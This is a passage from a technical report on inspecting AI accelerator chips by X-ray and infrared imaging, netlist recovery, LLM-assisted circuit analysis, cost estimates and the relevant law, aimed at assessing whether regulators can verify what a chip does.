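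Aidukas and colleagues, who include several of the 2019 team, write that high-resolution X-ray methods still lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. Harack and colleagues' claim therefore holds for a whole accelerator, although X-rays can resolve modern circuits.

### Scanners that fit in a laboratory

An inspector may not be able to take a chip to a synchrotron, or may not want a foreign institute to handle it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a tabletop alternative inside a scanning electron microscope (SEM), with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The team coats the back of the chip with platinum. The microscope's electron beam strikes the platinum and generates X-rays in a spot about 100 nm wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuit and cast an enlarged shadow on a detector,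 without a lens. In the latest version, the spot is 10.26 micrometres from the wiring and the detector is 256 mm away, which gives a magnification of about 25,000.

*A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the early system, which reconstructed features down to 160 nm in a chip from a 130 nm process. Its 240 sensors measured the energy of each X-ray, which helped to reject stray X-rays but made the system very slow. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing these sensors with a commercial camera of the kind that synchrotrons use. The imaging time for the same region of the same chip fell from about 240 hours to just over 10, and the paper estimates that less than two hours would have given comparable quality. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, but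 about 1.6 times worse in depth because here too the chip could turn only part of the way.

Most commercial X-ray scanners resolve between 300 nm and 1 micrometre, so this is an advance, but it is still far too coarse for imaging an accelerator's circuitry. The average NAND gate in Rubin would be about two resolvable points wide. The table applies each scan's rate to the area of an H100 die, ignoring differences in resolution.

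| Scan | Area | Detail | Time | Same rate, H100 die |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Holler and colleagues, overview | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | 30 h | 31 years |
| Holler and colleagues, close-up | 40 µm circle | 19 nm | 60 h | 4,400 years |
| Kang and colleagues, all angles | 26 × 38 µm | 27 nm image elements | 11 h | 1,000 years |
| NIST, earlier detector | 25 × 10 µm | 160 nm features | 240 h | 89,000 years |
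| Fonseca and colleagues | 25 × 10 µm | 75–80 nm | 10 h | 3,700 years |

Even the lowest-resolution scan in the table would take decades. The NIST figures also make the method look better than it would on an intact chip, because the team had thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres and removed the upper wiring until only six layers remained. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged a region without cutting it out of the larger circuit. This does less damage than making a pillar, but a chip without its upper wiring no longer works.

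### Infrared light through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but is fairly transparent to infrared light with wavelengths longer than about 1.1 micrometres. Makers of large processors usually mount the die face down, so removing the cooler and any lid exposes the back of the silicon. Infrared light can pass through it, reflect off the transistors and lowest wires, and return to a camera. Heavily doped silicon absorbs more light and may need thinning, but polishing is often enough.

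At this wavelength, an ordinary microscope lens cannot separate points much closer than 0.6 micrometres. A silicon lens pressed against the die can improve that to about 0.2 micrometres. In Rubin, a spot 0.6 micrometres wide would cover about 18 NAND gates, so the image shows memory arrays, repeated processing blocks and the borders between them, but not single gates. The lowest metal layer also hides most of what lies above it.

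Infrared imaging with a motorised stage could cover a whole H100 die in hours. At 0.3 micrometres per pixel, the die comes to about nine billion pixels, or some 900 frames from a ten-megapixel camera. An inspector with a trusted chip for comparison could also find fairly small differences. The 14-micrometre security block from Ansari's paper would be more than 20 resolvable points across, so an extra block that size in an otherwise empty area ought to be noticeable. The same transistors scattered among ordinary logic would be much harder to spot, and a change to a few gates would not show up at all.

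### What is left of the chip

Infrared light at these intensities does not harm a chip. The main risk is mechanical damage to an expensive package when someone removes the cooler and puts it back.

X-rays can stop a chip's transistors from working without moving any of its wires. They knock electrons loose in the insulation around the transistors, and some of the charge stays trapped there. This shifts the voltage at which a transistor switches and lets current leak when it should be off, which is why engineers test satellite electronics for radiation tolerance. Holler and colleagues discuss radiation damage mainly as a limit on resolution, and note that software can correct for small deformations of the sample. But a dose high enough to deform the structure is probably well past what an ordinary commercial chip can survive. Sharper images also need more X-rays, so the most informative scans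 are the most likely to ruin the chip. Kang and colleagues propose taking a sixteenth of the views, which would cut the dose in proportion.

Testing a working chip before and after scanning it could show whether it still works after a scan at a given resolution. The experiments above did not include this test. Aidukas and colleagues mention imaging a chip while it operates, but as a future possibility.

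Thinning alone does not necessarily destroy a chip. Manufacturers routinely thin memory dies to a few tens of micrometres before stacking them. Thinning an accelerator is riskier because its die is many times larger and gives off hundreds of watts, and thicker silicon helps spread that heat and keep the die flat. For the Swiss method, the inspector would also have to remove the die from its package, because X-rays at these energies could not pass through both. Returning the chip to service after that seems unrealistic.

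### Which questions these methods can answer

Infrared imaging is probably enough to identify a chip's model, because the arrangement of large blocks differs between designs. A commercial X-ray scanner can count the dies in the package and reveal a component that should not be there, at a far lower dose than a 19 nm scan. Neither method identifies the individual unit being inspected.

For a known block, infrared can confirm that something of the right size is in the right place. Laminography could then trace the block's wiring, if the chip's wires are coarse enough. A block 14 micrometres wide fits inside one 40-micrometre scan, so the work would take days rather than millennia. But the process leaves the chip unusable, and the inspector would need further scans to follow the connections that distinguish a live block from a decoy, because they extend beyond the field of view.

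Infrared can compare a whole die with a reference coarsely, while X-rays can compare a few patches finely. X-ray imaging also preserves the evidence, which is an advantage over delayering even when the chip can be sacrificed. Two laboratories could scan the same disputed patch in turn, then take the die apart to see which was right.

None of these methods can yet show what an entire unfamiliar accelerator does, so delayering is still the only way to find out. Infrared imaging is the only one quick and gentle enough to use on a fleet of chips that their owner wants back. It could reveal a substituted die or a large added block in each chip examined, but a change to a few gates might not show in the images, even if every chip had it.

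## Working out what the recovered circuit does

Even a perfect netlist of the H100 would be hard to read. If the chip's 80 billion transistors averaged four to a gate, it would list 20 billion gates, each identified only by a number. The designers worked with named modules and multi-bit numbers, but the software that turned their code into gates discarded the names, the module boundaries and any record of which wires together carry one number. It also merged gates from neighbouring modules and duplicated others. An inspector has to rebuild enough of this structure to say what the circuit is for.

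### From gates to an explanation

Karadağ and colleagues divide the work into four steps. Partitioning sorts the gates into groups that probably belong together. Module identification gives each group a function, such as addition. Algorithmic recovery establishes what the modules compute together over time. Sensemaking explains what that algorithm is for in the device. Analysts don't necessarily follow this order, and *CRESS* (2026) describes the work as exploration that depends on the target. For example, an analyst who has identified an adder can use it to correct the grouping of the gates around it.

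Suppose an inspector has recovered 14 logic gates and four flip-flops from one corner of a chip. Each flip-flop stores one bit until the next tick of the clock. All four connect to wire w5, which controls when they take in a new value. Flip-flops that share a control wire usually hold the bits of one number, so the software groups these four as a four-bit register. The 14 gates form another group. They take in the register's four outputs and four wires from elsewhere, and their results go back to the register's inputs.

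The inspector suspects the circuit is an adder but doesn't know which wire carries which bit. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find out. Because of carrying, each bit of an adder's sum depends on the input bits at its own position and all lower positions. Here the four output wires depend on two, four, six and eight input wires, which fits an adder and shows the order of the bits.

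The inspector now calls the register's value A, the incoming number B and the result S, and guesses that S = A + B, ignoring any carry beyond four bits. In a formal equivalence check, a program called a solver then looks for values of A and B for which the gates and the formula give different results. For four-bit numbers, it could try all 256 combinations. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to try, so the solver treats the gates and the formula as logical statements and tries to prove that their results never differ. If the laboratory had misread one XOR gate (output 1 when exactly one input is 1) as an OR gate (output 1 when at least one is), the solver would find values for which they do. For example, if that gate combined the third bits of A and B, the recovered circuit could give 4 + 4 = 12 instead of 8.

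After a successful check, the inspector can describe all 18 elements as a circuit that adds the incoming number to a running total when w5 is 1. Matrix multiplication needs circuits like this, but so would a meter that counts how much computing a customer has used, and the gates could be identical. To tell the two apart, the inspector has to follow B, w5 and the total into the rest of the chip.

The proof covers only the 14 gates, and only as they appear in the netlist. It would still hold if an extra gate outside the group detected one particular value of the total, so the inspector also has to account for every wire that leaves the group.

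### Arithmetic is the easier part

Extensive repetition in an accelerator's design makes its 20 billion gates easier to analyse. Each of the H100's 144 main processing blocks contains many copies of the same arithmetic units, so a multiplier identified once may recur thousands of times. If the blocks held half the chip's transistors, each would have about 280 million. An analyst who understood one block would then understand 40 billion transistors, provided software confirmed that the other 143 blocks matched it.

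Arithmetic also suits automatic methods. Klix and colleagues tested theirs on openly available FPGA designs and proved that between 1 and 91 per cent of a design's logic gates performed arithmetic, with an average of 32 per cent. The proven share was higher for signal-processing designs than for general-purpose processors, and an accelerator's processing blocks probably resemble the signal-processing designs more closely. The method may work slightly less well on a custom chip, though, because FPGAs have special gates for carrying digits that help the software find arithmetic, and a custom chip may not have them.

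The accelerator's remaining blocks schedule work, manage memory and power, start the chip, store keys and check firmware. They are irregular, and an inspector may find only one copy of each. The inspector has most reason to look in these blocks for a licence check or a remote shutdown, because they control whether the chip runs and whose instructions it follows. Some contain small processors, so the inspector would need their firmware as well as their gates.

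Control logic is hard to analyse because what it does next depends on what it did before. Designers often build it from state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of conditions such as "waiting", "checking" and "running". Published methods often look for a state machine as a small loop of gates that feed back into one another, but in real designs these loops tend to merge.

### Months of work on 5,046 gates

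Klix and colleagues ran into this problem with an iPhone 7 FPGA that Apple calls Maggie. Their case study is a useful measure of expert effort because they had no design files from Apple, though they had big advantages over someone who starts with the physical chip. The FPGA's configuration file came unencrypted with the phone's public firmware, so they needed no acid or microscope. Their software converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates, some of which do the work of several ordinary ones. They also knew from leaked schematics, firmware and patents that the chip controlled the Taptic Engine, the part that makes the phone's fixed home button feel as if it clicks.

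They used HAL, an open-source program for netlist analysis (*HAL*, 2025), and had to write many of their own tools. Using both software and manual work, they assigned 83 per cent of the gates to registers, arithmetic units and other structures. They could not fully separate the control logic. More than 5,000 gates formed a single group in which each could eventually affect all the others.

To get around this, they fitted an adapter board between the FPGA and the phone, recorded the signals that passed through while the circuit was running, and fed the recording into a simulation of the netlist. They traced numbers through the simulation over many weeks to derive equations for what the chip computed. They then wrote the equations as a Python program and checked its results against the recorded outputs. Even then, they needed a signal-processing expert to recognise the filters and the control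 loop that keeps the motor's movement on target.

The whole analysis took months, many of them spent building tools that later analysts would not have to build again. With the improved tools, the team redid one stage in days instead of weeks. They also went from netlist to high-level description in a few days on a second signal-processing design, which had 1,044 gates and a known answer.

The H100's netlist would be about four million times as long as Maggie's. The work would not take four million times as many months, because much of an accelerator repeats, but the irregular blocks alone could be far larger than Maggie. Another problem is that a recording shows only what the chip did during the recording period. This is enough to learn an algorithm the chip uses every day, but a hidden function that waits for a rare signal would stay idle throughout. The inspector could list the gates that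 never switched and study those, although the list would also include a lot of legitimate circuitry for testing and error handling.

### Eighty thousand mistakes

Simulation needs an accurate netlist. Maggie's initially had 36 wires with a missing end, which Klix and colleagues repaired by hand once they understood the surrounding circuitry. A netlist that comes from microscope images would have many more faults. Suppose a laboratory made only one mistake per million transistors:

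- H100: 80,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 80,000 mistakes
- Rubin: 336,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 336,000 mistakes

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent. The best rate Gehrmann and colleagues reported for their segmentation software was about one connection error per 160 metal lines.

How much the mistakes matter depends on what the inspector wants to know. The recovered netlist for a security block of 40,000 transistors would contain 0.04 mistakes on average, so the inspector would have about a 96 per cent chance of recovering the block perfectly. The netlist for one of the H100's processing blocks, which has 280 million transistors, would contain about 280 mistakes. An inspector checking whether anyone has altered a few gates somewhere on the die would have to distinguish any alteration from 80,000 mistakes in the netlist.

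Software can also find random mistakes by comparing the 144 copies of the processing block, since the same gate is unlikely to be wrong in two of them. Wherever the copies differ, people can recheck the images. The irregular blocks have no copies on the same die, so the laboratory would need another specimen to compare them with.

Karadağ and colleagues point out that almost all published algorithms assume a netlist without mistakes. In the 18-element example, if the laboratory lost the connection between one flip-flop and w5, the software might group the other three flip-flops as a three-bit register. The search for a four-bit adder could then fail even though all 14 gates were correct.

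Some mistakes in a recovered netlist are harmless. *Efficacy of Satisfiability Based Attacks in the Presence of Circuit Reverse Engineering Errors* (2020) examines circuits that work properly only with a secret key. In one case, the analysis found a correct key even though the netlist had a NAND gate where the chip had an AND gate. Other mistakes could produce a wrong key or no key. An inspector who doesn't know where the mistakes are can't tell in advance whether they will be harmless.

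### Methods that nobody else has checked

Research has concentrated on partitioning and module identification. Karadağ and colleagues found little research on algorithmic recovery, and for sensemaking they found only proposals for experts to analyze the circuit manually. Their example is the Maggie case study, which three of them, including Klix, also worked on.

Published results may overstate how well the early steps would work in an inspection. Some researchers test their algorithms on netlists that contain only arithmetic, or that design software has not yet optimised. *REVERSIM* (2023) notes that automated methods often do best in controlled settings.

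Karadağ and colleagues also tested how much of the published work others could repeat. Of the 187 papers in their survey, 31 offered software, images or other materials, making 30 artefacts because two papers shared one. Two research assistants with experience in the field spent at least six hours on an artefact before concluding that it would not run or did not reproduce the paper's main results. They did not ask the artefacts' creators for help, but they met two of the survey's authors every week for more than six months, and one author checked each assessment.

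The assistants obtained 24 artefacts in full and one in part. These included 20 software tools. They eventually got all 20 to run, but only six worked without trouble. Eighteen papers had both working materials and a result to test, and the assistants reproduced the key results of seven.

The assistants reproduced seven of the 187 papers, or 4 per cent. The other 180 are not necessarily wrong, since most of them published nothing to test. Of the 18 papers that the assistants could test, they reproduced 39 per cent, and the failures came mostly from missing data or scoring programs. Still, a regulator who wants a method that other people have shown to work has very few to choose from.

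A regulator that hires a contractor has the same difficulty, and must usually take the result on trust because the tools and data are proprietary. If it insisted on a copy of the netlist, its own staff could rerun the equivalence proofs with different software. It could also test the contractor's accuracy on a chip whose circuit it already knows. But it would still have to trust the contractor's images of the suspect chip, unless it had another laboratory image a second specimen.

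### What language models add

Language models can now do some of the middle steps quickly on small circuits. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a system that turns a netlist back into short, readable design code. The system cuts the netlist into pieces, each with all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related flip-flops. A model rewrites each piece, and a formal checker either proves that the rewrite is equivalent to the original or returns an input for which they differ. The system discards rewrites that keep failing, so a model's mistake can make the resulting code longer but not incorrect.

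Efe and colleagues count a run as successful if the final code is provably equivalent to the netlist and has more than 60 per cent fewer basic logic operations. 88 of 119 runs succeeded, compared with 7 of 152 attempts in which a model received the whole netlist at once. With a cheap model, the median cost was below one dollar. The team checked whether the models were reproducing memorised public designs. Given the whole netlist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered one public circuit in four of five attempts, but failed all five times after the team changed the circuit's behaviour. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, working piece by piece, recovered the changed version in all three runs. This is encouraging for work on proprietary chips, whose designs a model should not have memorised.

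*RTLREX* (2026) describes another system that combines a language model with formal checks. It recovers more of its test circuits than two earlier methods that don't use a language model.

*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to an inspection. AI agents received a written specification and a circuit of 2,072 standard cells, and were told that the circuit contained eight defects. They had to write tests that exposed every defect and accepted a correct circuit. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in 9 of 14 valid runs from the netlist and 2 of 4 from the layout file. It and a DeepSeek model failed 29 runs between them. In 26 of those runs, the tests missed at least one faulty version of the circuit, and in four they rejected the correct one. Missing a fault is the worse error for a regulator who wants to report that nothing is wrong.

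The agents also had a specification they could rely on, which a regulator who suspects the vendor would not have. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the task, the share of GPT-6.1-sol's actions that examined the netlist fell from 33 to 2 per cent, with no clear change in its success rate. It wrote its own model from the specification and compared that with the circuit in simulation. The model provider's safety filter also stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 attempts at this kind of task, so a regulator might need to arrange access with the provider first.

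The same team gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layout file of a small accelerator for softmax, an operation that turns scores into probabilities. In under ten minutes, the model produced code that matched the original in all of the more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Klix and colleagues needed months for Maggie, a circuit less than three times that size. However, the layout file gave the model the exact shape of every feature, and the softmax unit is probably more regular than Maggie.

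| Circuit | Size | Who analysed it | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Small state machine | 43 gates | Efe and colleagues, Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 10 runs |
| Small controller | 111 gates | Efe and colleagues, Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 10 runs |
| Softmax accelerator | about 1,900 gates | Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | Recovered in under ten minutes |
| Circuit with eight defects | 2,072 cells | Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol | 9 of 14 valid runs from the netlist |
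| Serial-bus controller | 4,909 gates | Efe and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 4 runs |
| iPhone 7 FPGA | 5,046 gates | Klix and colleagues, mostly by hand | Algorithm recovered after months |
| Part of an Intel 80386 | 20,794 gates | Efe and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol with an earlier version of the system | 1 of 2 runs |

Success depends on the model as well as the circuit's size. Haiku failed on the 111-gate controller every time, while GPT-6.1-sol recovered it in all three runs with the same system. But the largest circuit in the table has only about a millionth as many gates as the H100. Efe and colleagues split any piece with more than 600 gates, which for 20 billion gates would mean at least 33 million pieces before allowing for repetition. Models can work on those pieces in parallel, but it is harder to divide the work of proving that the assembled code matches the whole netlist, or of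 deciding what the code is for.

The models also depend on a correct netlist. Efe and colleagues hid which logic function each type of cell performed, much as if a laboratory had misidentified the standard cells. For the 43-gate circuit, 379 interpretations remained possible after simulation had ruled out the others. Sonnet wrote compact code for some of the wrong ones, and a formal proof would only confirm that the code matched the wrong interpretation.

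If the proof is correct, the new code also contains any function hidden in the circuit, and someone still has to notice it. One experiment suggests that models could help find such functions. Efe and colleagues took circuits that stay locked until they receive a particular sequence of inputs, and asked Haiku to find the sequence from the netlist. It succeeded in 52 of 60 attempts, but the circuits were small and it had been told there was a sequence to find.

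## Time, staff and money for one large accelerator

A laboratory has to image the H100's die and correct the images before anyone can analyse the chip's netlist. In 2017 Fyrbiak and colleagues called the cost of reverse engineering an unsolved measurement problem, because it depends on people's skill as well as on equipment. A public cost figure for a whole accelerator still seems to be lacking, but one can make a rough estimate from the size of the die and the prices public bodies have paid for similar instruments.

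### Imaging the die with one beam

Suppose an SEM images fifteen layers of the H100's 814-square-millimetre die at 5 nm per pixel, recording ten million pixels a second.

- Pixels in one layer: 814 × 10¹² nm² ÷ 25 nm² ≈ 33 trillion
- Time for one layer: 33 trillion ÷ 10 million per second ≈ 38 days
- Time for fifteen layers: about 565 days

The upper wires are much wider than the lower ones, so they don't need such fine images. Imaging a layer at 20 nm per pixel takes a sixteenth of the time, or a little over two days. If that resolution is enough for ten of the fifteen layers, the total falls to about 212 days.

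The pixel size may be too large, since the finest wires on current chips are roughly 10 nm wide and would each be only two pixels across. Halving it would quadruple the time. Fifteen layers may also be too few, since the 45 nm chip that Patel and colleagues took apart already had 24, counting vias separately. But Fyrbiak and colleagues show an image in which the vias appear as brighter dots on the wires, so one image can sometimes capture both.

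Imaging speed is the most doubtful assumption. A fast microscope can capture ten million pixels a second, but *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* describes imaging a smart-card chip at 10 microseconds per pixel, which is 100 times slower. At that rate, even the 212-day programme would take 58 years. To go faster, an inspector would have to accept noisier images and pay people to correct more mistakes.

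These figures also count only the time the beam spends recording. If the layer is imaged in square tiles 10,000 pixels wide that overlap by a tenth, and the stage takes two seconds to move and settle between tiles, a layer imaged at 5 nm per pixel would take 56 days instead of 38. Raith's *3D SEM image mosaics stitched over large areas and in 3D* advertises an instrument for this problem that combines an SEM with the precise positioning of a machine that writes circuit patterns. The company says ordinary SEMs have small fields of view and imprecise stages.

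At one byte per pixel, each 5 nm layer fills about 33 terabytes. Fifteen of them fill 488 terabytes, and the mixed programme fills 183 terabytes. These volumes are manageable, since a Harvard project to image a cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1,400 terabytes, according to ZEISS, which makes electron microscopes.

### More microscopes or more beams

Two microscopes can't scan the same die at once, so five microscopes would need five specimens, each stripped to different layers. Together they could finish the mixed programme in about 42 days. Because the images would come from five chips, this approach suits a study of the design but not of one suspect unit.

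A multi-beam microscope avoids this by scanning many parts of one specimen in parallel. ZEISS says its 91-beam model covers a square centimetre in around three hours at 3.5 nm per pixel. At that rate, one layer of the H100 would take about a day. At the coarser 5 nm setting, it would take 12 hours if the microscope captured the same number of pixels per second.

| Instrument | All fifteen layers at 5 nm | Five at 5 nm, ten at 20 nm |
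|---|---:|---:|
| One beam, 100,000 pixels a second | 155 years | 58 years |
| One beam, 10 million pixels a second | 565 days | 212 days |
| Five such microscopes, five specimens | 113 days | 42 days |
| One 91-beam microscope, maker's figure | 7 days | 3 days |

The last row is a sales claim, though not an absurd one. *Extending Multibeam SEM Technology to 331 Beams* (Riedesel, Müller and colleagues) describes a larger ZEISS prototype that photographed part of a delayered graphics processor, recording 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds at 5 nm per pixel. One layer of the H100 would need about 19,000 such pictures, before allowing for overlap. The 0.6 seconds excludes the time spent moving the stage between pictures, so it isn't enough to work out how fast the machine runs over a whole die.

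The machine's speed also depends on the image quality needed. ZEISS quotes pixel times as short as 12.5 nanoseconds, but if the wiring needed 10 microseconds per pixel, 91 beams would record only about nine million pixels a second. This very expensive machine would then be no faster than the single beam assumed above. It also detects secondary electrons, whereas laboratories usually prefer backscattered electrons for metal. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019), a conference talk, reported that reverse-engineering software had handled multi-beam images successfully, but only in preliminary tests.

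Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) describes SmartEM, a cheaper way to speed up a single-beam microscope. The microscope makes a quick, poor scan, then slowly rescans the places that software finds important or hard to read. This cut the time to scan a roundworm from about 1,400 hours to 200. The gain would probably be smaller on a chip's lowest layers, where fine wires cover nearly the whole surface and few areas can do without a slow scan.

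### What the equipment costs

Public contracts give a fair idea of electron microscope prices. The Publications Office of the EU lists one bought for €420,168 after a 2025 tender. NIST paid about $654,000 for one in 2023 (*Sole Source for Field Emission Scanning Electron Microscope (FESEM)*, 2023). The University of Southampton paid £1,445,700, or about $1.8 million, for one that can take whole 200 mm wafers (Contracts Finder, 2024).

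To remove a chip's layers, a laboratory would probably want an instrument that mills with ions and images with electrons in the same chamber. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues say these instruments have made it more practical to delayer large areas without moving the sample. The US National Institutes of Health bought one in 2025 for $1.8 million, according to HigherGov, and Find Tender's *UKRI-2659 Helios Hydra Multi-Ion Source DualBeam* (2023) lists another at £1,598,455 before tax. A year's service on a similar machine cost £97,545 (Contracts Finder, 2025), about 6 per cent of the UKRI machine's price. NIST bought a set of ion-beam and electron microscopes for $5.26 million, according to *Suite of Focused Ion Beam and Scanning Electron Microscope Instruments* (2023).

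Nobody seems to publish an exact price for a multi-beam microscope. The Harvard Gazette says "several million dollars", and $5 million is a guess within that range. The cost of polishing machines, etching equipment and fume extraction is also a guess, at $0.5 million in the low case and $2 million in the high one.

### Specimens and people

Nvidia publishes no list price for the H100. Press reports have mostly put it between $25,000 and $40,000, so the estimate uses $30,000 and $40,000. The number of chips the laboratory needs depends on its skill. If it has a 98 per cent chance of getting through each of fifteen layers without serious damage, it will finish 74 per cent of its specimens. At 90 per cent per layer, it will finish only 21 per cent. Two complete sets of images would use up about three chips at the higher success rate and about ten at the lower. Cross-sections and practice might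 raise these totals to five and twenty.

If a chip is ruined while its layers are being removed, the laboratory still has the images of the layers it has already finished, so that work is not wasted. Even twenty chips cost only $800,000.

Staff cost far more. Pay surveys don't usually list chip reverse engineering as a separate occupation, so the estimate is based on an assumed cost of $150,000 or $300,000 per person-year, including overheads.

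The largest item is correcting the images. Even on a conservative count of the H100's wires, the best published segmentation software would make about 50 million connection errors. In the low case, comparing repeated blocks removes half of these errors, and a person fixes each of the rest in ten seconds. In the high case, all 50 million remain and take thirty seconds each. At 1,800 working hours a year, the work takes 39 person-years in the low case and 231 in the high case. Neither figure includes time to find errors that the software failed to flag. Looking at every tile for one minute would add about 45 person-years if all fifteen layers were imaged at 5 nm.

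Nobody has published how long such corrections take on a chip like this, so the figures for seconds per error are the least supported in the calculation, though they are among the most important.

There is even less evidence on how long analysts would need to work out what the circuit does. Klix and colleagues, using their improved tools, took a few days to understand a design of 1,044 gates. If that means 260 gates a day, one team would need about 170 years for ten million irregular gates, a tiny part of the H100's 20 billion. Language models may shorten this a lot, but nobody has tried them on a recovered netlist of that size. The estimate allows 20 or 150 person-years for this work, which should be enough to map the main blocks and examine the suspicious ones closely, but not to explain every gate.

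| Reconstructing one H100 die | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microscopes and ion-beam instruments | $3.1M | $12.1M |
| Other preparation equipment | $0.5M | $2.0M |
| Servicing for two or four years | $0.4M | $3.4M |
| Chips | $0.15M | $0.8M |
| Storage and computing (a guess) | $0.3M | $3.0M |
| Preparation and imaging staff, 4 or 20 person-years | $0.6M | $6.0M |
| Image correction, 39 or 231 person-years | $5.8M | $69.4M |
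| Circuit analysts, 20 or 150 person-years | $3.0M | $45.0M |
| Total | about $14M | about $142M |

The low case has two ordinary SEMs and one ion-beam instrument. Each SEM images its own specimen, and both finish in about seven months if the speed assumption holds. The high case has a multi-beam microscope, a set of instruments like NIST's and a wafer-sized SEM.

The error rate affects the total cost more than any other input. The low and high cases both assume 0.62 errors per hundred metal lines, the rate that Gehrmann and colleagues reached on familiar chips. At their rate for unfamiliar chips, 5.53, correction alone would cost about $52 million in the low case and $620 million in the high case. Spending a few months labelling images of the target chip by hand before correcting anything would therefore be worthwhile.

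Both totals are also sensitive to image quality, so a laboratory could reasonably buy a multi-beam microscope to get better images by scanning more slowly, rather than to finish sooner. If slower scanning reduced errors by a tenth in the high case, it would save about $7 million, more than the microscope's assumed price. Doubling the cost of chips would add 1 per cent or less to either total.

### Smaller questions cost much less

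Few regulators need to recover the whole circuit. To identify the chip model, one or two people can photograph the die in infrared light through the back of the silicon, and perhaps cut a cross-section from a spare chip. This takes weeks at most, including any time needed to set up the equipment. The low figure below assumes that an infrared microscope costs $100,000, as no public contract price was at hand. The high figure instead adds the cost of an ordinary SEM.

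Examining one block is harder, but the small area helps at every stage. Fyrbiak and colleagues note that an analyst who knows the region of interest can focus on keeping it flat and neglect the rest of the chip. Suppose the region is one millimetre square, which is large enough to follow the connections around a small security block. At 5 nm per pixel and ten million pixels a second, each layer takes just over an hour. Even at the slower speed used for the smart-card chip, fifteen layers would take about 70 days. At the H100's average density, the region would contain about 60,000 connection errors, which one person could correct in one to four months.

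| | Identify the chip | Examine one block | Reconstruct the die |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips destroyed | 0–2 | 3–8 | 5–20 |
| Work | 2–8 person-weeks | 1–6 person-years | 63–401 person-years |
| Cost, buying the equipment | $0.1–0.8M | $2.8–7.7M | $14–142M |
| Cost, with equipment already in place | $0.01–0.13M | $0.3–2.4M | $10–128M |
| Duration | 1–4 weeks | 6–12 months | 2–4 years |

Most of the cost of examining a block is equipment, so an agency that can borrow a laboratory would save a great deal. It may also be able to hire a company that reverse engineers chips on demand, but these companies don't appear to publish prices for a job like this. Borrowing the equipment saves much less on a full reconstruction, because the agency still has to pay wages.

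Dizon-Paradis and colleagues also mention a faster approach called a Trojan scanner, which authenticates a chip without working out what the whole circuit does. An inspector with a trusted reference may therefore avoid most of the cost of analysts.

Nvidia announced the H100's design in March 2022 and that of its successor, Blackwell, in March 2024. It has since said it aims for a new generation about every year. An inspector can identify a chip well within that time, and can probably finish reconstructing one block before the next generation arrives. A full reconstruction that began the day the chip went on sale would take two to four years, and by then there could be as many as four newer designs.

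The result would arrive too late to inform the purchase, but it could still be useful to a state that keeps its chips for five years or more. Some of the work would also carry over to other chips made with the same process. A second chip may use many of the same standard cells, and images from the first would already be available to train the software. The first reconstruction for each process node should therefore be the most expensive.

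### Permission to look

Taking a chip apart is generally legal, but the permission is narrow. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives a designer exclusive rights over a chip's layout for ten years, but lets others reproduce the layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the techniques in it, or the circuit's logic and organisation. European Directive 87/54/EEC, from 1986, has a similar exception for analysis, evaluation and teaching. Neither law mentions government inspections, though recovering a circuit to see what it does easily fits the word "analyse".

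These exceptions limit only the right in the layout. Fyrbiak and colleagues say reverse engineering is legal in many countries for research, education and competitive analysis, provided the analyst does not infringe copyrights or patents. Firmware is the most likely source of legal trouble, because copyright covers it as software and the vendor usually encrypts it. American law restricts breaking that encryption, but exempts authorised information-security work by government employees and their contractors. A university must rely on narrower exemptions for research.

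Licence terms can limit this freedom. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows someone to learn a secret by disassembling a product they lawfully hold, unless they are under a valid duty not to. Someone who buys a bare accelerator second-hand may never have accepted such a duty. But a customer who installs the vendor's driver has normally agreed to a software licence, and these often forbid reverse engineering. How far such a clause applies to the chip itself depends on its wording and on the country. Karadağ and colleagues report that FPGA makers use licences to try to prohibit analysis of the configuration files.

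Sharing the results is harder than obtaining them. Karadağ and colleagues complain that the legal limits mostly restrict researchers who obey the law. A second laboratory may not be allowed to see an inspector's images, and sending it a restricted chip instead may require an export licence.

*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* offers a partial way round this. Lee, Wilson and colleagues trained software to generate layouts that resemble those in 505 small images of a smart-card chip, and to turn them into realistic microscope pictures. A segmentation model trained on 5,000 generated pairs of layouts and pictures did better on real images than one trained on 350 real images. They argue that a laboratory can share such a model without exposing the original design. That would help a second laboratory process its own specimen, but the second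 laboratory still couldn't check what the first had seen.

The cost table excludes lawyers and licences because no public figure exists for either. The delay may matter more than the fees, since a six-month wait for a licence would double the time needed for the quickest examination of a block.

### What a state can buy

Southampton's purchase shows that a university can afford a good microscope, but it would find it much harder to employ twenty people for two years to correct wires in images that it may not be able to publish. A state can pay for that work, and can destroy twenty accelerators without waiting for a grant. It can also put several instruments in one secure building, give its staff legal protection, and seize chips that a vendor is unwilling to sell to a laboratory.

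A government would struggle to hire enough experienced analysts quickly. Karadağ and colleagues point out that hardware reverse engineering has no large hobbyist community like the one for software, and no broad supply of trained people. The high case needs nearly 40 circuit analysts for four years. Even with the money approved, a government would probably have to train many of them first, and Nvidia could release another chip during that time.

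## Experiments in finding deliberate alterations

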